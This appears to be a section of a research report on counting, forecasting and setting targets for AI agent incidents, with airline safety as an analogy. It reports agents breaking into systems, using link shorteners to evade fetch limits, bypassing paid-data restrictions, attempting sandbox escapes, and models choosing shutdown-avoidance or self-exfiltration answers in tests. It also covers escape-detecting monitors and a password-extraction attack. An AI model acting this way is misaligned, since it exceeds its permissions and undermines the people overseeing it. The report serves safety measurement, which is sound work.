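Experts disagree about which part of the UK result deserves more attention. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell was mainly concerned that people give capable agents the tools and access to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the company Apollo Research, which studies scheming, was more concerned that agents from several developers had chosen unauthorised routes whenever these looked useful.

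The UK evidence supports both views. Some prompts wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution, but agents also overstepped when they had what they needed to solve it properly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that, in later simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

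### Searches that find more

Several of the incidents disclosed in 2026 were discovered because an earlier disclosure had prompted a search. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its 141,000 runs after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in. The fourth incident Anthropic found had happened in January, seven months before anyone noticed it. Charting incidents by disclosure date would show a surge in the summer and autumn of 2026, while charting them by date of occurrence would move at least this case back to the winter.

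Companies have also started to report less serious behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of case:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
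- It used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the break-ins and says the known cases had minimal real-world effects. It published them as part of a new effort to report on its models' behaviour more often. Cases like these might have gone unpublished a year earlier, so they add to the public total even if Claude behaves as it did then.

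The company's response will affect later figures too. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, so Claude can no longer submit forms on real websites during them. If Anthropic reports fewer such cases in 2027, the most likely reason will be that it removed the opportunities, and the drop will be poor evidence that Claude has improved.

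New safeguards can also increase the number of recorded incidents while reducing harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that stops an agent and alerts a person when the agent aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment. Each blocked attempt then produces an alert, whereas a failed attempt might previously have gone unnoticed in a long log.

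The largest total so far comes from anonymous sources cited in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published in September. They said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The cases include both successful and failed attempts, as well as tests in which companies tried to make their models misbehave. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm, and the sources expected the total to grow as the investigations continued.

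Mills notes that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small percentage of bad runs produces a very large number of cases. But the percentage may not be tiny. If 500,000 runs produced 20,000 cases, the rate would be 4%, at least 400 times the rate of moderate alerts in OpenAI's internal coding. Tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and a broader definition of what counts would probably explain much of that difference.

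In Mills's example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, where Anthropic had designed the tasks to be solvable only by escaping. The 1.5% is therefore close to a propensity, and multiplying it by the total number of test runs at a company would greatly overestimate the number of escape attempts.

### Data that could separate the four parts

Volume of use is the easiest part to measure, since developers know how many tasks and tool calls their systems handle each month. If they published these figures, outsiders could divide incident counts, such as Shaffer Shane and colleagues', by them. A 4.9-fold rise in incidents alongside a fourfold rise in tasks would mean that incidents per task rose only about 1.2-fold due to the other three parts. Those parts could still have changed a lot in ways that offset each other, such as more opportunities and better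 behaviour.

To measure opportunities per task, someone has to examine a sample of ordinary runs and record what the agent could have done at each step, including the harmful actions it never attempted. Anthropic's 0.8% figure for irreversible actions omits these unattempted actions. Developers would also need a record of each agent's permissions.

The most useful evidence about propensity comes from giving successive models the same opportunities. In Anthropic's simulation, which did this for one rare situation, the rate of severe harm fell from about 80% to about 30%. A 2.7-fold increase in such situations would cancel this large improvement. Incident reports can't provide this comparison, because the newer model also gets different users, tools and tasks.

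A company that keeps its old transcripts can measure changes in detection. It can run this year's monitor on last year's runs and count both years by the same standard. It can also plant known examples of misbehaviour and see how many the monitor catches. Comparing two sources of reports, as OpenAI did with its monitor and its employees, gives a rough limit on missed cases. If employees had independently reported 30 cases and the monitor had flagged all of them, then by the rule of three it could still miss up to about 10% of cases like those. The limit would not cover cases that employees never notice.

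Public posts, news stories and incident databases can't separate the four parts, because each records only the final product. They can reveal kinds of misbehaviour nobody thought to test for, and they don't depend on a developer's cooperation. They also differ greatly in what they miss. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news coverage, contained only a small fraction of the incidents they collected from X.

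Developers hold nearly all the data needed to settle the question, and they have an interest in the answer. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem with self-driving cars, where the operator has the best record of miles driven but also wants its cars to look safe. Anthropic has signed an agreement that lets METR investigate the four break-ins, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins. With that kind of access, independent researchers could estimate how many opportunities passed without an incident.

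## Forecasting from tests and logs to wider deployment

Even complete records of past runs cover only the tasks and permissions that agents had at the time. A forecaster may want to know what happens when agents do a hundred times as much of the same work, or when they get a permission they have never had. Researchers have a fairly good method for extrapolating to more of the same work, but it can fail badly when the work changes.

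### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A safety test might use a thousand queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. If the test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit is loose because it depends only on the number of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to get more information from the same queries.

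They start by estimating the probability that the model's answer to each query shows the bad behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. A tester who sampled one answer would almost certainly see a refusal whether the query works once in 10,000 tries or once in a billion, though the first is much more worrying.

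Next they look at how this probability rises among the worst queries. The threshold for the top 1% shows roughly what to expect from the worst query in 100, and the threshold for the top 0.1% does the same for 1,000. To extend the pattern, they convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

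> log(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. For a deployment of n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score:

> forecast score of the worst query in n = −(log n + b)/a

They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution it assumes. It assumes that −log p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a threshold of 1 in a million for the top 1% and 1 in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four, and the method assumes that it keeps falling by a third with each further tenfold increase in n.

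| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no harmful answers, but the forecast for a million queries includes one query that produces a harmful answer about once in 15 tries. The same curve gives the chance that at least one answer in the deployment is harmful. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

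### How far off the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They also tested three kinds of misaligned action: seeking power, avoiding being taken offline, and copying the model's own weights or important information elsewhere. For these, they generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up in a role such as sales or medical assistant, and then asked multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer. In one example from Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, the power-seeking choice is to "create new policies" and the other is to "analyze the existing policies".

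The forecasts started from 100 to 1,000 queries and mostly covered deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, up to almost 1,000 times larger. Jones and colleagues compared them with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They measured both methods' average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts these errors into factors.

| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Simpler method |
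|---|---|---|
| Worst query, dangerous instructions | 50 | 250 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 20 | 320 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned action | 11 | 13,000 |

Forecasts for the worst query were typically off by a factor of 50, though 72% were within a factor of ten. The other 28% must therefore have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. These misses were mostly on tiny probabilities, since the average error was less than two percentage points. When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten.

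The forecast probability of a misaligned answer under the worst system prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The simpler method's error in these cases was not much larger, at 18 points.

Multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what an agent does over 200 tool calls. The method would also need much more computation for agents. For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular answer without sampling, but a company would have to run each agent task many times. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 runs. If an agent takes a harmful action once in 1,000 attempts at one of those tasks, the action would usually not appear in that task's 100 runs.

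The most important limit is the assumption that new queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, that is, the same mix of requests in larger numbers. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the mix changes. They hoped that past queries would often represent future ones, but warned that attackers adapt and that people may use models in new settings as capabilities improve.

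### The kind of task the test missed

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out why these forecasts go wrong. Fitting a line to only ten points introduces noise, which on average pushes the forecast too high for almost any test and deployment sizes a developer would choose. The true pattern may also be curved, which can push the forecast either way. In ordinary cases the forecast ends up too high, which is the safer mistake. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts for the worst query were too low only 34% of the time.

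However, the forecast can be far too low if the test misses a rare kind of query that often causes failures. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case by telling a model to keep a password secret and then trying to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks they had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the ordinary prompts could not predict the effect of the optimised ones.

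They also took real prompts from toxic conversations in a public collection of chatbot logs and forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with a word from a blocklist. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. Developers therefore cannot rely on the tendency to forecast too high as a safety margin.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the online shop's tasks gives the agent access to the live password, and that the agent does serious harm in 5% of those tasks. A test of 500 tasks has a 61% chance of including no such tasks, while a deployment of 100,000 tasks would include about 100 and lead to about five incidents. In this case a larger test solves the problem, because a test of 5,000 tasks has less than a 1% chance of including none.

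A larger test does not help if the shop later gives the agent a new permission, such as issuing refunds. The old test contains no refund tasks, and it would still contain none if it were expanded to a million tasks. Wider permissions create new kinds of task, which an agent may often get wrong and the old test cannot include. Longer tasks can do the same, as when OpenAI's evaluations missed the failures of its long-running model.

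Small changes in the mix of queries can matter too. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. If a company finds that 99.9% of its agents' work is the same as last year, it has learned little about the worst of the remaining 0.1%.

The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. In the password test, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. The training needs safeguards, because in one run without them the forecasts improved but the highest chance of a leak rose from 11% to over 50%. The method also worked when the test and deployment prompts differed, but only because the training included samples of the deployment prompts. For a new permission, a developer would first have to collect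 such samples.

### Replaying a log under a different rule

Companies often have logs of their agents' actions and may want to use them to predict the effect of a new rule. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked out when this is possible. Suppose a monitor at the online shop scores the risk of each tool call from 0 to 1, and the software stops the task before any call that scores above 0.8. The log contains three tasks.

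| Task | Risk scores of the calls | Result at a limit of 0.8 | At a limit of 0.5 | At a limit of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | Finished | Finishes as before | Finishes as before |
| B | 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 | Finished | Stops before the second call | Finishes as before |
| C | 0.1, 0.9 | Stopped before the second call | Stops before the second call | Unknown |

The shop can judge the stricter limit of 0.5 without running anything, because every task either runs as before or stops at a point the log already covers. With the looser limit of 0.95, task C continues. The agent makes a call the shop has never allowed, sees a result nobody has recorded, and then takes further steps. The shop can't tell from the log whether the agent would have finished the job or deleted the orders table.

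The shop can only set bounds from the log. If the current rule stops 300 of 10,000 monthly tasks, loosening it could lead to harm in anywhere from none to all of those 300. Zhao and colleagues give an extreme example in which a company replaces a rule that blocks every action with one that allows every action. The same log is consistent with either a 10% or a 90% chance of damage, depending on a condition that nobody recorded.

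Even for a stricter rule, replay is valid only if nothing else changes and the agent doesn't know about the rule in advance. When Zhao and colleagues announced a rule in the agent's instructions, more tasks ended early than replay had predicted. The log must also record when any harm happened. Stopping task B before its second call would prevent damage done in the third call but not damage done in the first. In one of their experiments, Zhao and colleagues could certify that at most 6.4% of runs would cause harm using a log with this timing, and at most 15.9% using a log without it.

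A stricter rule can also put an agent in new situations if the agent may try again after a refusal. Zhao and colleagues recorded 7,200 runs of a coding agent in a sandbox where it could make any call, and counted violations of a safety policy as harm. They then considered two rules that would refuse risky calls but let the agent continue. To see what the agent would do after a refusal, they restored saved copies of the sandbox and reran only the runs that each rule would have interrupted.

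| | Harm rate possible from the log alone | Estimate after reruns | Rate with the rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Rule 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

Zhao and colleagues had decided to approve a rule only if they could show a harm rate of at most 25% and enough successful tasks. They could not decide on either rule from the log alone. After the reruns, they rejected the first rule and approved the second, and tests with the rules in force supported both decisions. Once the log existed, the reruns needed half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions. The models in these experiments were fairly small and were not trying to evade oversight, so reruns may be less accurate for agents that try to evade it.

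The shop could use the same approach by rerunning its 300 stopped tasks with the looser limit, on a copy of its systems where a mistake would harm nobody. If three of the reruns would have caused harm on the real systems, the shop could expect about three more incidents a month, with a plausible range of roughly one to nine instead of 0 to 300.

### Extrapolate volume, test permissions

Forecasters can therefore extrapolate from tests to a larger volume of work if the mix of work stays about the same, but they have to test wider permissions and new models directly. When Zhao and colleagues tried a new model on 99 logged runs, it acted differently from the log in every run, so the old log could not be used to predict its behavior.

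Volume and permissions often grow together. New customers bring new kinds of task, and people log their agents in to more sites. A company can check for this by comparing each month's tasks with the ones it tested, looking at the type of task, the tools used and the systems the agent reached. A new kind of task needs its own trial, even if it makes up a tiny part of the total.

Zhao and colleagues recommend logging agents under the most permissive stopping rule that is still safe, because a company can later use that log to judge every stricter rule. A sealed copy of the shop's systems would be a good place to collect such logs, since the rule can be much looser there.

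### A forecast with three scenarios

A forecaster should separately project the number of tasks, the calls per task and the share of calls that are opportunities for harmful action, because they have different causes and limits. This table uses invented multipliers for one year.

| Scenario | Tasks | Calls per task | Share that are opportunities | Opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | × 2 | × 1.2 | × 1 | × 2.4 |
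| Middle | × 4 | × 2 | × 1.2 | × 9.6 |
| High | × 8 | × 4 | × 1.5 | × 48 |

A year later, a company that started with 4,000 opportunities a month, like the one in the earlier example, would have 9,600, 38,400 or 192,000 a month. If its agents' propensity stays at 1 in 100,000 and incidents are independent, the chance of at least one incident in a month rises from 4% to 9%, 32% or 85%.

A share cannot pass 100%, so its forecast needs a cap. A share of 65% that grew by half every year would reach 98% after one year and 146% after two. The share of action tools is already high enough for this to matter. One solution is to multiply the odds instead of the share. A share of 65% means odds of 65 to 35, or 1.86. Raising the odds by half each year gives a share of 74% after one year and 81% after two, and later shares approach 100% without passing it. For a share as small as 0.8%, the two calculations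 give almost the same answer.

The true cap is often much lower than 100%. If only 5% of an agent's calls go to systems that hold live data, opportunities to damage that data can't exceed 5% of calls until someone widens the agent's access. Any growth beyond such a cap comes from new permissions and belongs in a separate part of the forecast:

> expected incidents = opportunities under existing permissions × measured propensity + opportunities under new permissions × propensity in trials

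In the middle scenario, existing permissions lead to 0.38 expected incidents a month. Suppose the company also lets its agents issue refunds, which adds 1,000 opportunities a month, and the agents behaved well in all 1,000 trials of refunds. By the rule of three, the new permission could still cause up to three incidents a month. Refunds would add less than 3% to the number of opportunities but could cause about eight times as many incidents as the existing permissions. More trials of refunds would improve this forecast far more than a better estimate of growth in tasks.

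The range of 2.4 to 48 comes from setting all three factors low together or high together. If they vary independently, high values of some will partly offset low values of others, and combining the ranges on a logarithmic scale gives roughly 4 to 26. The right range is probably between these two in width, because a more capable model can lead people to delegate both more tasks and longer ones.

The range also widens quickly. The high scenario has 20 times as many opportunities as the low one after a year and 400 times as many after two, so a forecast for the next few months, revised often, is more useful than a single forecast for several years. After three months, the number of tasks would have grown by 19% in the low scenario, 41% in the middle one and 68% in the high one, so a company would soon know which scenario it was closest to.

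### How past forecasts turned out

Comparing past forecasts with outcomes helps us judge whether such ranges are wide enough. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most were too low. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

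Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. A forecaster who sees agent use accelerate faces the same choice and has good reason to include the recent rate in the forecast range, even if it seems too fast to last.

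Some forecasts were close or may prove too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for several AI benchmarks were close. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On a cybersecurity benchmark, however, they were 20 percentage points too low. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

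Businesses have also sometimes overestimated their own future use of AI. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, described by TechInformed, compares the share of businesses that expected to use AI within six months with the share that did. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. Expectations were accurate by the end of 2025, when just over 20% of businesses expected to use AI within six months and just over 21% did.

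Such plans can give early warning of faster growth. The think tank EIG noticed that the share of businesses expecting to use AI began to rise in August 2024, and that actual use sped up about six months later. However, a count of businesses is a poor measure of how much they use AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a US Census Bureau working paper, 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment. The survey question also changed in November 2025, from asking about AI in producing goods or services to asking about AI in any business function, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). A forecaster who joined the old figures to the new ones could mistake the effect of the broader question for growth in AI use.

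Forecasts about agents in particular have often been too high. Sam Altman forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code by that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks both as missed. Only one of the five forecasts it had settled by September came true. However, the site collects the most prominent public predictions, so it probably includes more bold claims than a typical set of forecasts.

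It can be hard to tell whether an adoption forecast was right. The consultancy Gartner expected about 40% of business applications to contain AI agents by the end of 2026, while its survey of chief information officers that year found that only 17% of organisations had deployed agents, according to 虎嗅网's *2027年最重要的AI趋势* (2026). These figures are compatible because they count different things. *Agentic AI im Unternehmen* (Januschewsky, 2026) distinguishes between applications with an agent feature, companies with a pilot project and companies with an agent in live operation. Opportunities for harmful action depend most on the number of tasks agents carry out in live operation, which none of these three counts measures.

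The forecasting errors Todd lists for AI use and revenue would fit within the invented ranges. Use of AI at work was about 1.4 times the forecast, and Anthropic's revenue was about 1.7 times the figure in *AI 2027*, while the high scenario has twice as many tasks as the middle one. But these are totals for a whole economy or a large company, which grow more steadily than use of a single new product. The 98-fold rise in ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls from January to August 2026 was twice the high scenario's growth in opportunities for a whole year. A company in its first months with agents needs a wider range, including a scenario in which the project stalls. Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

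Forecasters may predict permissions less well than volume. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who predicted AI's technical progress well have a weaker record on politics, the economy and culture. The evidence is mainly one well-known scenario, whose technical forecasts held up better than the rest. Whether agents are allowed to move money or change live systems depends on managers, regulators and customers as well as technical progress. Outsiders have to guess what these people will decide, but a company sets its own agents' permissions and can run the trials before granting new ones.

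## Risk targets when use is growing: airlines after 1997 and AI agents

A company that has forecast its agents' incidents still has to decide how many it will accept. It can set a rate target, which limits incidents per task, per action or per opportunity, or a count target, which limits the total number in a period. The choice makes little difference while use is stable, but when use grows, a company can meet its rate target every month while its incidents multiply. Airlines faced this problem in the 1990s, and official records show their targets and the results.

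### A crash almost every week

*Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* (Weener, 1992) reported that the world's airlines had been losing about 1.5 jets per million flights for 15 years. Weener, who led Boeing's safety engineering for airliners, expected the rate to fall slowly but traffic to grow faster, which could mean five more accidents a year by 2005. TIME's *Our Regularly Scheduled Crash* reported a Boeing forecast of 20 to 25 fatal losses a year by 2005, up from about 13 a year in the 1980s.

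The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) cited a Boeing projection that, unless the global accident rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost weekly by 2015. The fatal accident rate in the United States was 0.3 per million departures and had hardly changed in two decades. The commission called for cutting that rate by a factor of five within ten years.

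The *Safety Report* (2016) from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, estimates that airlines made about 33 million scheduled departures in 2015. At Weener's rate of 1.5 losses per million departures, airlines would have lost about 50 aircraft that year. ICAO recorded six fatal accidents. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 18 aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond repair, leaving out deliberate acts. The comparison is rough because each source counts slightly different flights. Still, traffic had grown enough for the old rate to produce almost one loss a week, and losses stayed well below that because the rate fell.

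Weener had wanted the annual number of accidents to stay level, which is a count target. The commission chose a rate target strict enough to lower the number too. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors, estimated that the United States would go from six fatal airline accidents a year to nine by 2007 if the rate stayed flat, and to two if it fell by 80%. That fivefold cut would far more than offset the expected growth in flying. If opportunities for harm grow 24-fold, as in the invented company, the same cut leaves 4.8 times as many incidents.

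### Sixty-five safety projects

The commission reported after an unusually bad period for US airlines, which had 13 major fatal accidents with 841 deaths between July 1994 and January 1997, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2007). Government agencies, airlines, manufacturers and unions responded by forming the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST).

CAST started with the three types of accident that killed the most people: flying a working aircraft into the ground, losing control in flight, and crashing on approach or landing. For each type, a team of experts reconstructed the events that led to past accidents and proposed measures that might have prevented them. A second team assessed whether each measure was technically possible, affordable and quick enough to introduce. The experts on aircraft flown into the ground studied 10 well-documented accidents and found 106 possible measures,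 which the second team reduced to eight projects.

By October 2007 CAST had completed 40 of its 65 projects. Membership was voluntary, but each organisation sent officials senior enough to commit it to action. CAST estimated the cost at $540 million over 13 years and the savings from fewer accidents at more than $670 million a year.

Some of the most effective measures in aviation are safeguards that work even if pilots make as many mistakes as before. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to install devices that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Weener reports that US airlines went from several of these crashes a year to none, and had no more until a few around 1990. Early devices gave so many false warnings that crews often checked their other instruments before responding, even though they might have only seconds to pull up. Claude Code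 users accepted at least 93% of permission prompts, so they had a similar reason to stop taking the prompts seriously.

### Down 63%, 73% or 83%

In 2007 the airlines had 0.022 fatal accidents per 100,000 departures, averaged over three years, missing their target of no more than 0.010 (Department of Transportation results summary, *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met*). The improvement was still large, but its size depends on the measure.

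| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Fatal airline accidents a year, 1994–96 to 2005–07 | From 6 to 2 |
| Deaths in these accidents a year, same periods | From 266 to 28 |
| Fall in accidents according to the department | 63% |
| Past risk that CAST's projects would remove, by its own estimate | 73% |
| Fall in fatality risk from 1998 to 2008 according to the FAA | 83% |

The FAA's figure comes from its *Out Front on Airline Safety*. Even the department's 63% does not quite match its target. If a rate of 0.010 is an 80% cut, the starting rate was about 0.050, and a fall from there to 0.022 is a 56% cut.

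The airlines missed the rate target but had only two fatal accidents a year, the number GAO had expected if they met it. They would therefore have met a target of two fatal accidents a year, probably because departures hardly grew. Six accidents a year at a rate of 0.050 imply about 12 million departures, while two a year at 0.022 imply about 9 million, or at most 12 million if the department rounded down.

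CAST was not responsible for the whole fall. The baseline years included the bad run of accidents, so part of the fall was probably a return to normal, and the FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations. The numbers are also small, so they are volatile. At two accidents a year, one extra crash raises the three-year average by a sixth. After the FAA missed its 2006 target, FlightGlobal quoted the agency's head, Marion Blakey, as saying that the rate was so low that it was becoming harder to improve.

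The FAA then changed the measure. From 2008 it limited deaths to 8.88 per 100 million people on board, and it aimed to halve the risk by 2025. At the 800 million passengers that the FAA had once forecast for 2007, the limit would permit about 71 deaths a year, fewer than one crash of a full medium-sized airliner can cause. A later federal progress report, *Increase Aviation Safety*, covers five years in which the limit fell from 6.7 to 5.7. The actual rate never exceeded 0.76 in those years, so such a limit does little to push an industry to improve in an ordinary year.

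### A count target for private planes

The same programme set a target of 350 fatal accidents in 2007 for general aviation, which covers private planes, helicopters and air taxis. The target was a count because the FAA did not trust the accident rate. It knew how many fatal accidents there were, but its only data on how much people flew came from a voluntary survey.

A count target is harder to meet when use grows faster. When officials set the target at 350 fatal accidents for 2007, they expected 437 if nothing improved, so the target required a 20% reduction. A newer forecast of flying hours raised the expected number to 484, so the same target then required a 28% reduction. GAO still considered it too easy, because there had been only 354 such accidents in 1999.

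The FAA later lowered the 2007 limit to 331, and the final count was 313, according to *Detailed Information on the FAA Aviation Safety Assessment*. General aviation therefore met its target with a 19% fall from the late 1990s, while the airlines missed theirs with a fall about three times as large, so whether an industry meets its target depends heavily on how ambitious the target is.

Once the survey had improved, the FAA decided to replace the count with a rate. It had already done this for runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway at the wrong time. The agency's *Portfolio of Goals FY 2008* (2008) explains that a rate accounts for yearly changes in activity. This is a good reason in an industry that grows by a few percent a year.

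Both rate and count targets can be met partly by preventing the least deadly accidents, a problem GAO identified. Of 85 fatal airline accidents from 1988 to 1997, 12 happened on the ground near the gate and killed one person each. They made up 14% of the accidents but less than 1% of the deaths. Officials could have made quick progress towards the target by preventing these, but chose to work mainly on crashes that killed many people. A company that sets a limit on its agents' incidents likewise has to avoid focusing on those that are easiest to prevent but matter least.

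### What airlines had and agents lack

The risk per departure depends little on the length of the flight. Weener found that two-thirds of aircraft losses happened during takeoff, initial climb, final approach or landing, which take up six minutes of a typical 100-minute flight. GAO therefore recommended counting departures, although the Department of Transportation was counting flight hours at the time.

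AI agents have no unit of use comparable to an airline departure. A task may take 45 seconds or several hours, and a tool call may read a file or delete a database. Developers also do not publish the number of opportunities for harmful action, whereas US airlines report their departures to the government.

Airline accidents also had to be investigated. The National Transportation Safety Board has a legal duty to determine their probable cause, and the FAA takes part in every investigation the board leads. CAST's experts depended on reports from such investigations to reconstruct what had gone wrong. METR was able to investigate the four Claude break-ins because Anthropic agreed to it.

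Finally, aviation changed slowly enough for this method to work. In 2000 the FAA expected use of large airlines to grow by 4% a year. Weener (1998), in *Integrated Safety System Design and Future Developments of Large Commercial Airplanes*, expected the airline fleet to double over 20 years. A team could spend a year studying old crashes and still learn something about next year's flights. By contrast, two-year-old accident reports on AI agents describe models, tools and permissions that many companies have since replaced.

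### A fourfold improvement every year

Under a count target, the propensity an agent may have depends on the number of opportunities:

> permitted propensity = permitted incidents ÷ opportunities

The invented company began with 4,000 opportunities and 0.04 expected incidents a month. To keep to 0.04 incidents with 96,000 opportunities, it needs an agent that goes wrong at most once in 2.4 million opportunities. By the rule of three, the company would need about 7.2 million independent trials with no failures to show this. An agent ten times safer than that would pass this test only 74% of the time.

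Gathering the evidence from live use takes 75 months both before and after the growth, because more use produces evidence faster but the count target requires proportionally more of it.

If opportunities double every six months, permitted propensity falls fourfold each year.

| | Opportunities a month | Permitted propensity | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
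| After 1 year | 16,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1.2 million |
| After 2 years | 64,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 4.8 million |
| After 3 years | 256,000 | 1 in 6.4 million | 19.2 million |

Airlines aimed for a fivefold improvement in a decade and fell short. At this pace of growth, a fivefold improvement would hold the number of incidents level for 14 months. The 53% drop in flags for more serious misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would offset about six and a half months of growth. A company can also use safeguards to meet the target. If it halves its agents' propensity to attempt harmful actions in a year and halves the share of attempts that get through, it achieves the fourfold improvement it needs for that year, but it will need another fourfold improvement the next year.

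### One company under five targets

The choice of target changes what the invented company has to do after growing 24-fold. Each limit in this table equals the company's performance at the start.

| Target | Limit | Expected incidents permitted a month after growth | Propensity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate per opportunity | 1 in 100,000 | 0.96 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Rate per tool call | 1 in 12.5 million | 0.48 | 1 in 200,000 |
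| Rate per task | 1 in 250,000 | 0.12 | 1 in 800,000 |
| Count | 0.04 a month | 0.04 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| Limit on opportunities | 4,000 a month | 0.04 | 1 in 100,000 |

A company that promises not to let its incident rate rise could mean any of the first three rows, and the loosest of these allows eight times as many incidents as the strictest. To meet the target in the last row with the same agent and all 30,000 tasks, the company has to remove 23 of every 24 opportunities.

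The strongest argument for a rate target is that benefits also grow with use. The company's agents complete three times as many tasks as before, and its customers presumably value the extra work. Under a fixed count, the company would have to turn away useful work or make each new customer's tasks safer than the last one's. A fixed count would also be unfair between companies, since a business with 100 tasks a month could have 100 times as many incidents per task as one with 10,000 and still have the same total.

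A count of agents' incidents also leaves out the incidents that humans would have caused doing the same work. Suppose that human engineers would delete live data twice as often as the agent does in the same jobs. Moving jobs to the agent would then reduce total deletions, but a target for the number of ag

incidents alone could block the move. A company also has more control over its incident rate than over its total number of incidents, because it can retrain or restrict an agent but can't easily predict how many customers will use it next year.

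A company can improve its incident rate without making anyone safer. For example, if an agent starts reading every file twice, it makes more calls, so its incidents per call fall. A rate per opportunity for harm avoids this problem, but it doesn't limit growth in those opportunities.

### Harms that nobody can undo

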